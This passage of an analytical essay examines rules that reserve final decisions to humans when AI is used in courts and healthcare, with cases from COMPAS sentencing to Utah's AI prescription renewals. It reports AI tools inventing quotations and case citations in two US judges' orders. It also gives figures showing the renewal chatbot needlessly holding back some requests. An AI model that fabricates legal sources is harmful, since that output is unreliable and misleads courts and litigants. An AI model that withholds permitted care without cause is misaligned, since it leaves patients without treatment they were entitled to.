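| Italy, Article 15 | Interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, issuing rulings | Assistance, with the justice ministry's authorisation for now | Article 15 sets no penalty |
| EU, recital 61 and high-risk entry | The final decision | Research and help with applying the law, under high-risk duties | Penalties for breaking the duties, none for the recital |
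| China, 2022 opinion | Every judicial decision | Evidence review, similar cases, drafting, court management | The judge answers for the ruling; no specific penalty |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Final authority over every AI output | Summaries, transcripts, draft texts; riskier uses with audits | Courts must shut down banned systems; monitoring is not disciplinary |
| Colombia, T-323 | The reasoning and the decision | Support that the judge discloses and verifies | The ruling may be invalid if AI replaced the judge |
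| UNESCO, guidelines | The decision | Support under human oversight | Nothing |
| England and Wales, guidance | Responsibility for everything in the judge's name | Summaries and administration; legal research and analysis discouraged | The guidance sets no penalty |

#### Italy and the European Union

The Italian government's original bill would have allowed AI "exclusively" for organising and simplifying the courts' work and for legal research. The final article has no such limit. Galgani reads it as letting judges use AI even for the evaluative parts of their work, as long as they remain accountable for the decision. She prefers this version, arguing that attempts to separate instrumental tasks from deciding are unreliable and that a stricter rule would only lead judges to hide their use of AI.

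Her argument explains why the legislature gave up on restricting assistance, but it also shows that Article 15 covers a very broad kind of decision (D) while barely specifying the condition a judge must meet (C). A judge who skims an AI draft and signs it has still formally assessed the evidence and applied the law herself.

In October 2025 the CSM, the governing council of Italy's judges, issued advice on using AI in the justice system. Its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025) invokes transparency, proportionality and the judge's autonomy. The council updated its position on 22 July 2026, a change that La Magistratura (2026) calls a "controlled opening".

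Recital 61 of the EU AI Act (European Union, 2024) states that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity", but a recital only helps courts interpret a law and imposes no duty of its own. The wording would be a loose standard even if it were binding. The Act's list of high-risk uses is binding, and it includes systems that assist judicial authorities "in researching and interpreting facts and the law". The duties attached to that list should make the software better and easier to oversee, but a judge could still follow its output every time.

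#### China and Brazil

China's wording is the closest to a red line. The Supreme People's Court bars AI from deciding in a judge's place in any case, "disregarding technology advancement", so better software would not lift the ban. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must keep an assistive role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

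The same opinion gives judges the right to refuse AI assistance or to stop using it. But it also encourages courts to develop software that flags rulings that deviate from the usual standards and checks the courts' work for irregularities. If such a warning goes to a judge's superiors, she is free to ignore the recommendation but may have to explain herself afterwards. Uniform rulings are a reasonable goal, but pursuing them this way somewhat limits the judge's freedom to disagree. According to an atlas by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, China has no dedicated statute on AI in criminal proceedings, and training is neither mandatory nor systematic.

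Brazil's council is the only one of these bodies to explain in any detail how judges must keep control of decisions made with AI. Courts may not use a language model to make decisions autonomously, without the judge's guidance, interpretation, verification and review. The judge remains fully responsible for the ruling and the information in it, and must be able to see the premises and method behind a result and correct it. The council also bans any system that makes human review impossible.

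The council also forbids basing judicial decisions on software that predicts crime or reoffending from people's traits or behaviour. Its ban, unlike the European one, isn't limited to predictions based solely on a profile, so it would probably rule out the risk scores that American judges read before sentencing.

Brazil's rules on drafting are looser than the European Commission's. The council considers software low-risk if it produces text to help a judge write a ruling, provided that the judge gives the instructions and supervises the final version. But it considers software high-risk if it reaches conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts. A language model that drafts a judgment does both, so its classification may depend on how the court describes the task.

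The judge chooses whether to mention AI in the decision, so parties may never learn about such a draft. The court's internal system must still automatically record any use of AI. The council's AI committee monitors breaches "without disciplinary character" but can report them to a body with the power to act.

#### Colombia and England

Of the seven texts, only the Colombian ruling reviewed a real judgment. A mother in extreme poverty had sued a health insurer that charged fees for her autistic son's care. In January 2023 the appeal judge confirmed that the boy was exempt from the fees, and copied ChatGPT's answers to several questions into his judgment. The Constitutional Court took up the case partly because it was unclear whether a judge or a machine had decided it.

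In August 2024 the Court found that the judge had not handed over his function to ChatGPT, because he had reached his decision before using it. In his ruling, he first stated his position, then the relevant constitutional provisions and precedent, then his solution to the case, and only then announced that he would put questions to ChatGPT. The Court upheld the ruling's validity but criticised him for falling short on transparency and responsibility, though he had protected the boy's privacy by entering no personal data.

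The Court relied on the human-first arrangement but had weak evidence that the judge had followed it. The order of the paragraphs in a judgment shows how the judge presented his reasoning, and he could have consulted ChatGPT before writing any of them. A dated note of his provisional view or the log of his ChatGPT conversation would have been more convincing.

The Court laid down twelve principles, including human control and the "non-replacement of human rationality", and gave the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers the courts, four months to publish a guide. The council sent the judgment to judicial staff nationwide with its *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024) and issued its guidelines in December. According to El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados que utilizan ChatGPT*, Colombia's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer in 2026 for filing nonexistent legal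 material that he had generated with AI and not checked.

Judges in England and Wales don't generally have to disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment, with or without AI. But in 2025 Christopher McNall, a tax tribunal judge, explained that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the papers in a dispute over the disclosure of documents. He said he had checked the summaries, had not used AI for legal research, and took responsibility for the decision. His account goes further than the guidance requires, and the parties could use it if they suspected that a summary had left something out.

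UNESCO's *AI Essentials for Judges* (2026) sorts court uses of AI into administrative support, document analysis and decision support. It states that AI "cannot – and should not – replace judges", but Galgani points out that it puts no barriers between the three categories.

### What a sentencing score may do

The best-known ruling on the subject is older than all of these texts. In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending from a defendant's record and an interview. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge referred to the scores when he ruled out probation,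 and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula its developer kept secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records behind the score and that the judge had weighed other factors too.

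However, the court limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may consider a score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, or setting the terms of that supervision. The judge may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

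These uses are hard to separate in practice. If a judge concludes, partly from the score, that supervising an offender in the community would be unsafe, prison is usually the only option left. The court therefore allows judges to consider a score when deciding whether community supervision is safe, but not to let it settle the nearly identical question of whether to imprison the offender.

The court also required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to carry five written warnings:

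- The company treats as a trade secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the score.
- The score identifies groups of high-risk offenders and can't identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- It compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.
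- Its developers designed it for the corrections department's decisions after sentencing.

These are good reasons for caution, but they don't explain how a judge should use the score. If it may be too high for minority defendants, she would need to know by how much before she could correct for it. The court that wrote the rule also lacked an understanding of COMPAS, according to Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result but wrote separately that this had been a significant problem in the case.

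The requirement of independent reasons is also easier to meet than it looks, because any competent judge can find other factors in a criminal record to support a sentence she has already chosen. The trial judge later said that he had used the scores to corroborate his view and would have imposed the same sentence without them. That may well be true, but nobody can check it, because he saw the scores before he announced the sentence. Under the human-first arrangement, an appeal court could compare a judge's provisional sentence with the final one.

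### Payment orders and the Estonian robot judge

Some courts issue orders that no judge reads, and did so long before language models existed. In Germany, a creditor can apply online for an order to pay. A central court's software checks the application and issues the order under the court's seal, and the law requires no signature. The order includes a notice that the court has not examined whether the debtor owes the money. The debtor has two weeks to object. If he does not, the creditor can obtain an enforcement order, which the debtor has another two weeks to contest. An objection at either stage takes the dispute to an ordinary court.

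This resembles the appeal arrangement. Few people object to it, probably because many of these debts are undisputed and a judge would have no evidence to assess. But it relies on people opening their post, so a man who spends six weeks in hospital could come home to find a bailiff collecting a debt he never owed.

The EU's procedure for cross-border debts allows more automation of the judgment itself. Under a 2006 regulation, the court examines whether the claim "appears to be founded", and it may automate this examination. According to the preamble, the examiner need not be a judge. The defendant then has 30 days to object. EU law therefore accepts a brief automated assessment of a claim's merits, while under recital 61 of the AI Act the final decision should stay human.

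The AI Act avoids part of this conflict because its definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so the German system probably falls outside the Act. If a court replaced it with an AI system that drafted payment orders from the case data, the Commission would class the new system as high-risk because it comes so close to the decision. In Italy, a judge would have to issue the order. Yet the debtor would receive much the same letter, with the same deadline, with either system.

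In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000, with an appeal to a human. The story spread widely. In February 2022 Estonia's justice ministry denied it, stating that no such project existed and that nobody in the public sector had the ambition to create one. The ministry was instead looking for ways to automate procedural steps. That is a much smaller plan, but the German example suggests that "procedural" steps can include an order that lets a creditor seize someone's wages.

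### An arbitrator that drafts the award

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept a third person's ruling. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers such cases, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing. The association used more than 1,500 past construction awards to help build it. Both parties must agree to use it. They submit their documents, the system summarises their claims, and they can correct the summary. The system then assesses the claims and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs the award.

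Most arguments for a human final decision are weak in this kind of arbitration, because the state punishes nobody, the dispute is about money, and both sides chose the procedure. The association may still need a human for legal reasons. French law on domestic arbitration, for example, allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator, and a losing party could use the lack of one to resist paying. An arbitration body would therefore want a human reviewer's signature whether or not the review improved the result.

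The human arbitrator should review the draft thoroughly, because American courts rarely overturn an arbitration award for a mistake of law or fact, and the arbitrator may be the last person who can correct it. But the product is cheaper than ordinary arbitration only if the reviewer spends much less time than someone who starts from the documents. If reading the file takes six hours and the fee covers two, the reviewer will mostly check whether the draft is coherent, and language models are good at writing coherent text. In the EU the system would count as high-risk, since the AI Act treats arbitration like court proceedings when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

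### The American orders of 2025

In the summer of 2025, cases before two American federal judges tested how much a judge's signature on a ruling guarantees. On 30 June, Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, a lawyer pointed out in a letter to him that his opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

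On 20 July Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who weren't in the case, referred to statements that weren't in the file and quoted words that weren't in the law. He replaced it after the state's lawyers asked for an explanation, and at first attributed the problems to clerical errors.

In October, both judges replied to Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked whether they had used AI. Neals said that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges admitted that the drafts had gone out before their usual checks. Neals put his policy in writing, and Wingate introduced a second review of every draft and required staff to attach printed copies of cited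 cases.

Every system in the table would attribute these orders to the judges, and by that standard a human decided both cases. But neither judge noticed that his order contained things that did not exist, so it is hard to believe that he had read it carefully. In Guterres's terms, the judges answered for decisions they had not fully made. Because they had signed the orders, the lawyers knew whom to write to, and each judge had the power to withdraw his order and had to account for it in public.

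American judges relied on other people's drafts long before AI. Law clerks write many first drafts, and in state courts the winning side's lawyer often prepares the order. On the same day as Neals's opinion, a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling because the trial judge had signed a lawyer's draft that relied on two nonexistent cases. Relying on drafts was tolerable before AI partly because a clerk who misread a case was still citing a real one. A judge who checks only whether the argument makes sense will catch many of a clerk's mistakes but miss a persuasive quotation that a language model made up.

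Opposing lawyers caught the errors in both federal cases, which is encouraging for disputes where both sides have good lawyers. A tenant or prisoner without a lawyer would be much less likely to look up the citations. A rule for judges also does little when, as Neals described, the judge doesn't know that anyone has used AI. Brazil's automatic record would help if staff used the court's own software, but it wouldn't include an intern's use of ChatGPT in another window.

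## Healthcare: what is reserved to clinicians and patients

A judge's ruling settles a case until somebody appeals, but in healthcare three parties can each make a different final decision. Suppose a surgeon diagnoses arthritis in a 70-year-old woman's painful knee and recommends an operation. She decides whether to have it, and her insurer decides whether to pay. The surgeon needs her consent to operate, but he can refuse to perform an operation he considers useless. The insurer can't forbid the operation, but for most patients a refusal to pay has the same effect.

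Guterres's rule doesn't specify which of these people must decide, and people in healthcare give different answers. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Which parts of healthcare are off limits to AI?*, Joe Depa, the chief data and AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, says patients and their families should make the final choice about any treatment. He would open all administrative work to AI and says working out what insurance covers takes up clinicians' time, but for the woman with the bad knee, the insurer's answer may matter as much as the diagnosis.

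### The clinician's decision and the patient's

Italy had already put the healthcare half of the rule into law when Guterres spoke. Article 7 of Law 132/2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) lets AI support prevention, diagnosis, care and the choice of therapy, but always leaves the decision to "those who practise the medical profession". Patients have a right to know that AI is in use, and AI may not restrict access to care based on discriminatory criteria.

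Like Article 15 on the courts, Article 7 covers many decisions but barely specifies what the human must do. It sets no penalty, even for a hospital that leaves the doctor out entirely. It's also unclear whether the article prohibits software that other EU countries allow to work alone. Article 3 of the same law rules out new duties for AI systems beyond those in the EU AI Act, so a manufacturer could argue that Article 7 changes nothing. A cautious hospital would probably read Article 7 as a rule for its own staff and keep a doctor in charge.

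The article doesn't mention the patient's decision. FNOMCeO (2025), the federation of Italy's medical associations, likewise says the decision must always go to medical professionals. Italian law on informed consent still applies, even though a literal reading of that statement would let the surgeon overrule the woman with the bad knee. According to University of Pavia (2026) training material, the doctor must describe the diagnosis, the benefits and risks, the alternatives and what happens if she refuses. The courts expect doctors to cover normal and foreseeable risks without overwhelming patients with detail, and to tell them more when they ask specific questions, so a patient who asks how often the software is wrong should get a proper answer.

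The first principle of the World Health Organization's (WHO) June 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health is that humans should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. The WHO proposes a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians evaluate a system during development and again once hospitals are using it. This is supervision of the system as a whole. The WHO doesn't ask a clinician to approve every result, so its proposal would be compatible with software that decides individual cases alone.

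The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, takes a stricter position. In the statement it adopted in Porto in October 2025, it prefers the term "augmented intelligence" and wants a physician to stay involved in clinical decisions and keep responsibility for them. Neither document binds hospitals. The association may be right, but doctors also have a professional interest in remaining indispensable.

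#### The American line between advice and a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software differently depending on whether a professional can check its reasoning. Under a federal law of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart trace.
- It works with medical information of the kind clinicians ordinarily discuss, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
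- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that compares a patient's blood pressure with a published guideline and shows the doctor that guideline can meet all four criteria. A program that reads X-rays is a medical device even if a radiologist carefully checks its results. A program that tells patients directly which medicine to take is also a medical device.

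In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of these conditions. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer the doctor a list of options. Under the new guidance, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That makes sense if there really is only one good treatment, but a single answer gives the doctor less of a prompt to consider alternatives than a list does.

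Software that crosses the FDA's line can still make decisions alone if its maker convinces the FDA that it is safe and effective enough to do so, which means the line is not a red line. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, expects it to be very hard to "carve out" parts of healthcare that are off limits to AI, and would rather focus on how clinicians and AI share the work.

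### The insurer's decision

American legislators have been much more willing to set firm limits on insurers. California's SB 1120 allows software to approve care but not to refuse it. A refusal must come from a professional who is competent in the clinical issue and who considers the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and her individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it. A doctor who signed refusals in batches without opening the files, as Cigna's former employees described, would break this law.

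Other states followed with similar laws in 2025, but there are important differences in their wording. Maryland's law is close to California's. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent medical judgment. Nebraska prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a refusal. Texas bars companies that review claims from making a refusal "wholly or partly" with an automated system.

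Suppose software rates a knee operation as unnecessary, and a doctor who has read the file agrees and refuses to approve it. This is lawful in Nebraska, because the doctor had a basis for the refusal other than the software's rating. In Texas, the patient could argue that the software made part of the decision, and the insurer would reply that it only informed the doctor. The Texas wording is closer to the French act of 1978, which kept computed profiles out of judgments altogether, than to Guterres's rule.

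These laws leave large gaps. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that big employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work. It also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older people. The best-known lawsuit about AI and coverage concerns Medicare Advantage.

#### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

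In 2022, 91-year-old Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle in a fall. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, stopped paying for his nursing home care after he had received 19 days of physical therapy. His family paid about $150,000 for his care until he died the following year. In November 2023, his estate and other families sued the company in federal court in Minnesota.

The lawsuit is about nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with millions of earlier ones and estimates how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions and helps staff and families plan a patient's care.

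Since 2024, Medicare rules have required insurers to consider each patient individually and to have a physician or another suitable professional review any refusal on medical grounds. Both sides therefore accept that a human had to decide, but they disagree about whether one did. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the program predicted. If that is right, staff had little freedom to disagree with the program, since 1 per cent of a predicted 20-day stay is under five hours.

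The families also claim that the program is wrong 90 per cent of the time, because patients who appealed won more than nine times in ten. This is a poor measure of its accuracy because only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, according to the same lawsuit. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. A US Senate committee found better evidence of a change in UnitedHealth's decisions. The company refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, while it was automating more of the process. The increase doesn't prove that the software caused the refusals.

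In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, reasoning that UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that doctors and clinical staff would make coverage decisions. The parties then disputed which internal documents the company must hand over. The ruling didn't settle whether nH Predict had been used to decide coverage. But it suggests a modest way to enforce human decisions where no statute requires them, since customers who were promised a doctor's judgment can sue the company for not providing it.

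#### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 the US government began its own pilot of AI in coverage decisions, called WISeR, which runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers traditional Medicare, which had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. Technology companies now check requests for approval for a short list of services the government considers prone to waste, including some knee operations for arthritis. Doctors who don't request it in advance face a review before Medicare pays.

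Software may help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one, as under California's one-way rule. However, the companies that employ these clinicians earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request. The government adjusts the payments for quality and audits the decisions, which should help, but a company still earns more when its clinician refuses a doubtful operation than when she approves it. Opponents in Congress tried to block the pilot's funding in 2025, but it started on schedule.

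### Decisions that regulators already leave to machines

When money isn't the main issue, regulators have let machines decide quite a lot. Take a strict version of Guterres's rule: no result takes effect for a patient until a clinician has judged that patient's case. It would ban all or part of each of the following:

| System | The machine decides | When it is unsure | Who is liable | Would the strict rule ban it? |
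| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetic eye screening | Whether the patient needs an eye specialist | Staff retake the photographs, then refer the patient | The developer of the first system has accepted liability for its errors | Yes, for patients it clears |
| Normal chest X-rays | That an X-ray shows nothing abnormal | A radiologist reads the X-ray | The maker for defects, the hospital for careless use | Yes |
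| Skin cancer triage in England | That a mole or patch is harmless | A dermatologist looks at it | The hospital for negligent care, the maker for defects | Yes, if nobody reviews the discharge |
| Closed-loop insulin | How much insulin to give, every few minutes | The pump returns to a preset rate and sounds an alarm | The maker for defects, the clinician for negligent settings | Yes, unless prescribing the pump counts as deciding |
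| Prescription renewals in Utah | Whether to renew a medicine | A doctor employed by the company takes over | Unclear, and no court has ruled | Not while doctors approve each renewal, but yes afterwards |

**Diabetic eye screening** is the oldest of these. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes should have their eyes checked about once a year. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give this kind of diagnostic result without a specialist reading the images. An assistant in an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another check in 12 months.

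The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's findings with those of experts who had better photographs. IDx-DR identified 173 of 198 patients with more than mild disease (87.4 per cent) and correctly cleared 556 of 621 without it (89.5 per cent). The FDA accepted these results, but it has since authorised competing systems, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

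However, 25 patients with the disease would have gone home for a year. A strict rule would have prevented this only if a specialist had looked at every photograph, and the device exists because specialists don't do this. When it authorised the device, the FDA noted that about half of Americans with diabetes don't see an eye doctor each year. The developer's founder, an eye specialist, accepted liability on the company's behalf. The American Medical Association recommends that developers of all autonomous systems do the same.

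ChestLink, an AI system made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. As a safeguard, it issues a report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves all others to a radiologist.

In 2023 the Danish radiologist Louis Plesner and colleagues tested an AI tool for clearing normal X-rays without a radiologist. They used X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients and judged the results against the readings of a panel of specialists. The tool caught 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, but it would have cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or about 8 per cent of all the X-rays. The radiologists' original reports had identified 72 per cent of the abnormal X-rays, though many of the misses were minor findings that a busy radiologist may have left out on purpose. A rule that a human must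 read those 120 X-rays would therefore take up radiologists' time and probably not make patients safer.

Several English hospitals use software called DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, to triage suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph a suspicious mole through a magnifying lens, and DERM classifies it. If DERM classifies the mole as harmless, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without seeing a dermatologist. In 2025 NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments, recommended DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. There were few data on people with black or brown skin. A system can pass a blurred photograph to a clinician when its confidence is low, but it may misclassify moles with high confidence in patients of a kind that was rare in its training data.

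In all three cases, the machine may decide alone that the patient needs nothing further, and a human takes over if something might be wrong. California's rule for insurers, by contrast, lets the machine approve the care a doctor requested but requires a human to make any refusal. Yet a sick person can go untreated either way, whether an insurer refuses care or a diabetic is sent home for a year after an automated eye scan.

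I think the difference is reasonable because an insurer gains from every wrong refusal, while a hospital that misses a melanoma may have to pay for it. The makers of the screening systems also had to show how often their systems miss disease, while nobody required such a test of nH Predict. But these are reasons to ask who profits from a mistake and who has measured the error rate, and neither question depends on whether a human makes the decision.

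Closed-loop insulin fits the pattern less well because the machine treats the patient. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and the pump raises or lowers the dose, though the patient usually still has to enter meals into the pump. A strict rule requiring approval for each dose would mean waking someone several times a night, making the treatment unworkable. A sensible rule could handle the pump like an implanted defibrillator, with a doctor setting its limits in advance for a particular patient.

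### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system, Doctronic's chatbot, renew prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but that Utah can waive its own laws for companies with promising technology. A patient opens Doctronic's website, proves her identity and answers questions about her health, and the chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If there are no problems, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy.

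The service costs $4 and covers about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle addictive drugs.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a plan to reduce human review in steps. For each group of medicines, Doctronic's doctors approve the first 250 requests before they go to the pharmacy and check the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, the system works alone unless its own rules require a clinician. In the terms used for the bail example, this moves from AI first to something weaker than a veto, since the patient may have taken the pills before a doctor checks the request.

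In October the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The early results therefore show what would have happened without the doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the remaining cases it indicated that more information was needed, and the doctors considered this too cautious in 31 per cent of them.

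Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed 720, and a doctor would have objected to about 65 of those. It would have held back the other 280, about 87 of them needlessly. An objection doesn't always mean that a renewal was dangerous. According to State of Utah slides, the clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If that holds up, a second doctor would have objected to a similar number of the first doctor's renewals.

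Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the reviewers behind the first published results were Doctronic's own physicians. Doctronic claims 97 per cent agreement and no harm to patients. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to check, and in 13 of the renewals reviewed, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and saw a safety concern, according to Nonalgorithmic. The same article reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a 72 per cent renewal rate unless many patients gave up or weren't eligible, so the percentages probably describe only part of the requests.

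#### What the system can't see

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot from the news and in April called for its immediate suspension. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused, arguing that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every decision. That is a good argument for the first phase, but it doesn't apply to the later ones, in which medicines are renewed without a physician's review at the time. The American College of Physicians, a professional body for specialists in internal medicine, objected to that step.

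The doctors argue mainly that a renewal is often when somebody notices a change. A pharmacy database shows which medicines a patient has collected, but not that her kidneys have got worse, that she is pregnant, or that a hospital stopped the medicine last week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes all this, and also that such information matters most for long-term conditions, the kind the pilot covers.

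This weakens the safeguard that a doctor takes over when the software's result is uncertain. The X-ray software has the whole image and can detect when something looks unusual, but Doctronic's system may get no indication that information is missing. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

The state replies that human renewals are often no better informed. In many practices, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests with little time for each. In Utah, a pharmacist may supply up to 30 days of most medicines in an emergency, or repeat the last quantity, without asking the prescriber. The memorandum therefore recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or talk to a doctor. A strict requirement would exclude many of the about 22 per cent of adults in Utah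 who have no primary care provider.

I find this convincing as a criticism of ordinary renewals, but less so as a defence of the pilot. The pharmacist at least sees the customer and may remember her. The memorandum also relies on the claim that the list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure medicine on the list. It would require current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots too, and would remove flecainide, a heart drug, from the list. If those conditions apply, the riskiest renewals will go back to a doctor anyway.

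#### Who pays for a mistake

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient knows whom to sue. Under the pilot, she might have to consider suing the developer, a doctor who approved an earlier batch of other patients' requests, the state and the pharmacy. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

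The State of Utah slides list clearer liability terms among the improvements. But in JAMA Internal Medicine at the end of August, the researchers still described terms that cap damages, require private arbitration and deny that the service creates a doctor-patient relationship. Doctronic does have malpractice insurance for its AI. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't decided who is liable, mostly because nobody has asked them to yet.

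The FDA has mostly stayed out. As the 2016 law is worded, a system that acts on a patient's answers without a professional checking its reasoning looks like a medical device. But Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so for now the pilot operates without the kind of trial that IDx-DR had to pass.

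Mello considers most of the medicines low-risk and worries more that one approval leads to the next. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah approved in October. One lets Nolla Health use AI to prescribe treatment for mild to moderate acne. Acne creams are fairly harmless, but this AI starts treatments, which the state had ruled out for Doctronic nine months earlier. As with Doctronic, clinicians initially review prescriptions before they are issued, but may later review some only after they are issued.

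### A clinic with no doctor

Officials in Utah defend these pilots partly by citing a staff shortage. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40 per cent of today's providers to have retired by 2035. But Doctronic has doctors who approve renewals and take over difficult requests, so the alternative to the machine's decision in Utah is usually a slower or more expensive human one. A proper test of the rule requires a place where no decision would be made without the machine.

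Suppose a rural clinic has a nurse and an X-ray machine, and the nearest radiologist is a day's journey away. The clinic screens 1,000 people for tuberculosis, and ten of them have it. It can afford 200 laboratory tests. Software reads the X-rays and picks out the 200 people most likely to be ill, including nine of the ten who have tuberculosis. The nurse tests those 200, treats the nine and sends the other 800 home.

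The strict rule forbids the software to send anyone home, and nobody else at the clinic can read an X-ray. If the nurse tests 200 people at random instead, she will find two cases on average. The rule would leave seven more people with an infectious and often fatal disease.

The WHO has in effect accepted this argument. In March 2021 it recommended that health services may use such software instead of human readers to screen people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis. Three months later, it published the principle that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. The two positions are consistent if control means choosing the software, setting its threshold and checking its results, but not if it means judging each X-ray.

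Muyskens and colleagues, who wrote about the spine software in Singapore, would remove the human from the decision if the AI is at least as accurate as experts, an error does little harm, the gain in wellbeing is large, and the task isn't essentially a human one. Tuberculosis screening does well on the last two conditions. The harm depends on the type of error. A false alarm leads to one laboratory test, but a patient whose disease is missed goes home with an illness that could kill him and infect his family.

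He would have gone home undiagnosed without the software too. Still, a wrong all-clear can be worse than no answer, because a man who believes his lungs are healthy may ignore his cough for months. The clinic can easily reduce this risk by having the nurse tell everyone she sends home to come back if a cough lasts more than two weeks. A person who can talk to patients has to give this advice, but she doesn't have to be able to read an X-ray.

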